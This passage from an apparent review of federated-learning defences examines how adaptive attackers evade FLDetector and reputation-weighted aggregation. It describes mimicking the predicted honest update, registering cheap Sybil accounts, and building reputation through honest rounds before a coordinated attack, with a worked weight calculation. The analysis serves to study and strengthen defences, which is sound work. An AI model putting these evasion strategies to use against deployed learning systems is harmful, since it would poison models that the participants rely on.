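Attackers who know the defence can do far more damage. Khan and colleagues showed this with FLDetector, which predicts each participant's next update from its previous one and removes participants who stray too far from the prediction. Their attacker makes the same prediction and adds a harmful change about as large as an honest participant's usual deviation. In a test on handwriting from 300 real writers, 60 of whom acted as attackers, the server removed none of the attackers. An attacker could try something similar against *FLARE*'s consistency score, since attackers know their own past updates exactly.

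A realistic share of attackers is harder to judge. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) criticises tests with unrealistically many attackers who take part in every round. The criticism is fair when attackers have to break into other people's devices. In a test by Khan and colleagues with about 300,000 users of a programming forum, plain averaging was unaffected when fewer than 2 per cent of users were hostile. Reaching 2 per cent would mean taking over about 6,000 devices. But an attacker who can register accounts freely doesn't have to take over devices, so for an open project even a 60 per cent share may be too low.

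The forum test also shows that earned reputation can't work when nearly every participant is a newcomer. The server picked 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds, which makes 75,000 places for 342,477 users. At least 78 per cent of users would never take part, and with random selection only about 2 per cent would take part more than once. Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector unsuitable for such projects for the same reason.

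### The missing experiment

None of the four main experiments included the most important test of earned weight, in which an attacker builds up good records under many identities and then attacks with all of them together.

| Experiment | Earned reputation | Attack adapted to the defence | Identities added during training | Good behaviour before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tertulino and colleagues | No | Partly, through noise | Yes, at round 10 | No |
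| *FLARE* | Yes | No, but some attackers imitated honest updates | No | Yes, in 70% of rounds |
| Hybrid Reputation Aggregation | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* | Yes | No, but the backdoors were hard to detect | No | Yes, for up to 60 rounds |

*FLARE* rules out the combination by assuming that participants "cannot forge identities". *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* acknowledges that an attacker could build trust and then attack selectively, but doesn't test this. The vote with 300 Sybils in OpenCLAW-Nexus came closer to testing the combination, but it measured decisions about finished models, not the weight of updates.

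The hospital test would overstate the robustness of a reputation system, because the Sybils attack as soon as they join, when their weight is lowest. The test would be easy to extend by having them train honestly first, using the real records they already have in the label-flipping test. Suppose the server keeps a moving average of scores with $\gamma = 0.9$, the ten hospitals start at 0.5, Sybils start at 0.05, and every honest update scores 1. If fifteen Sybils join after round 10 and attack at once, they have 8 per cent of the weight. If they first train honestly for twenty rounds, they have 58 per cent, compared with 60 per cent under equal weights.
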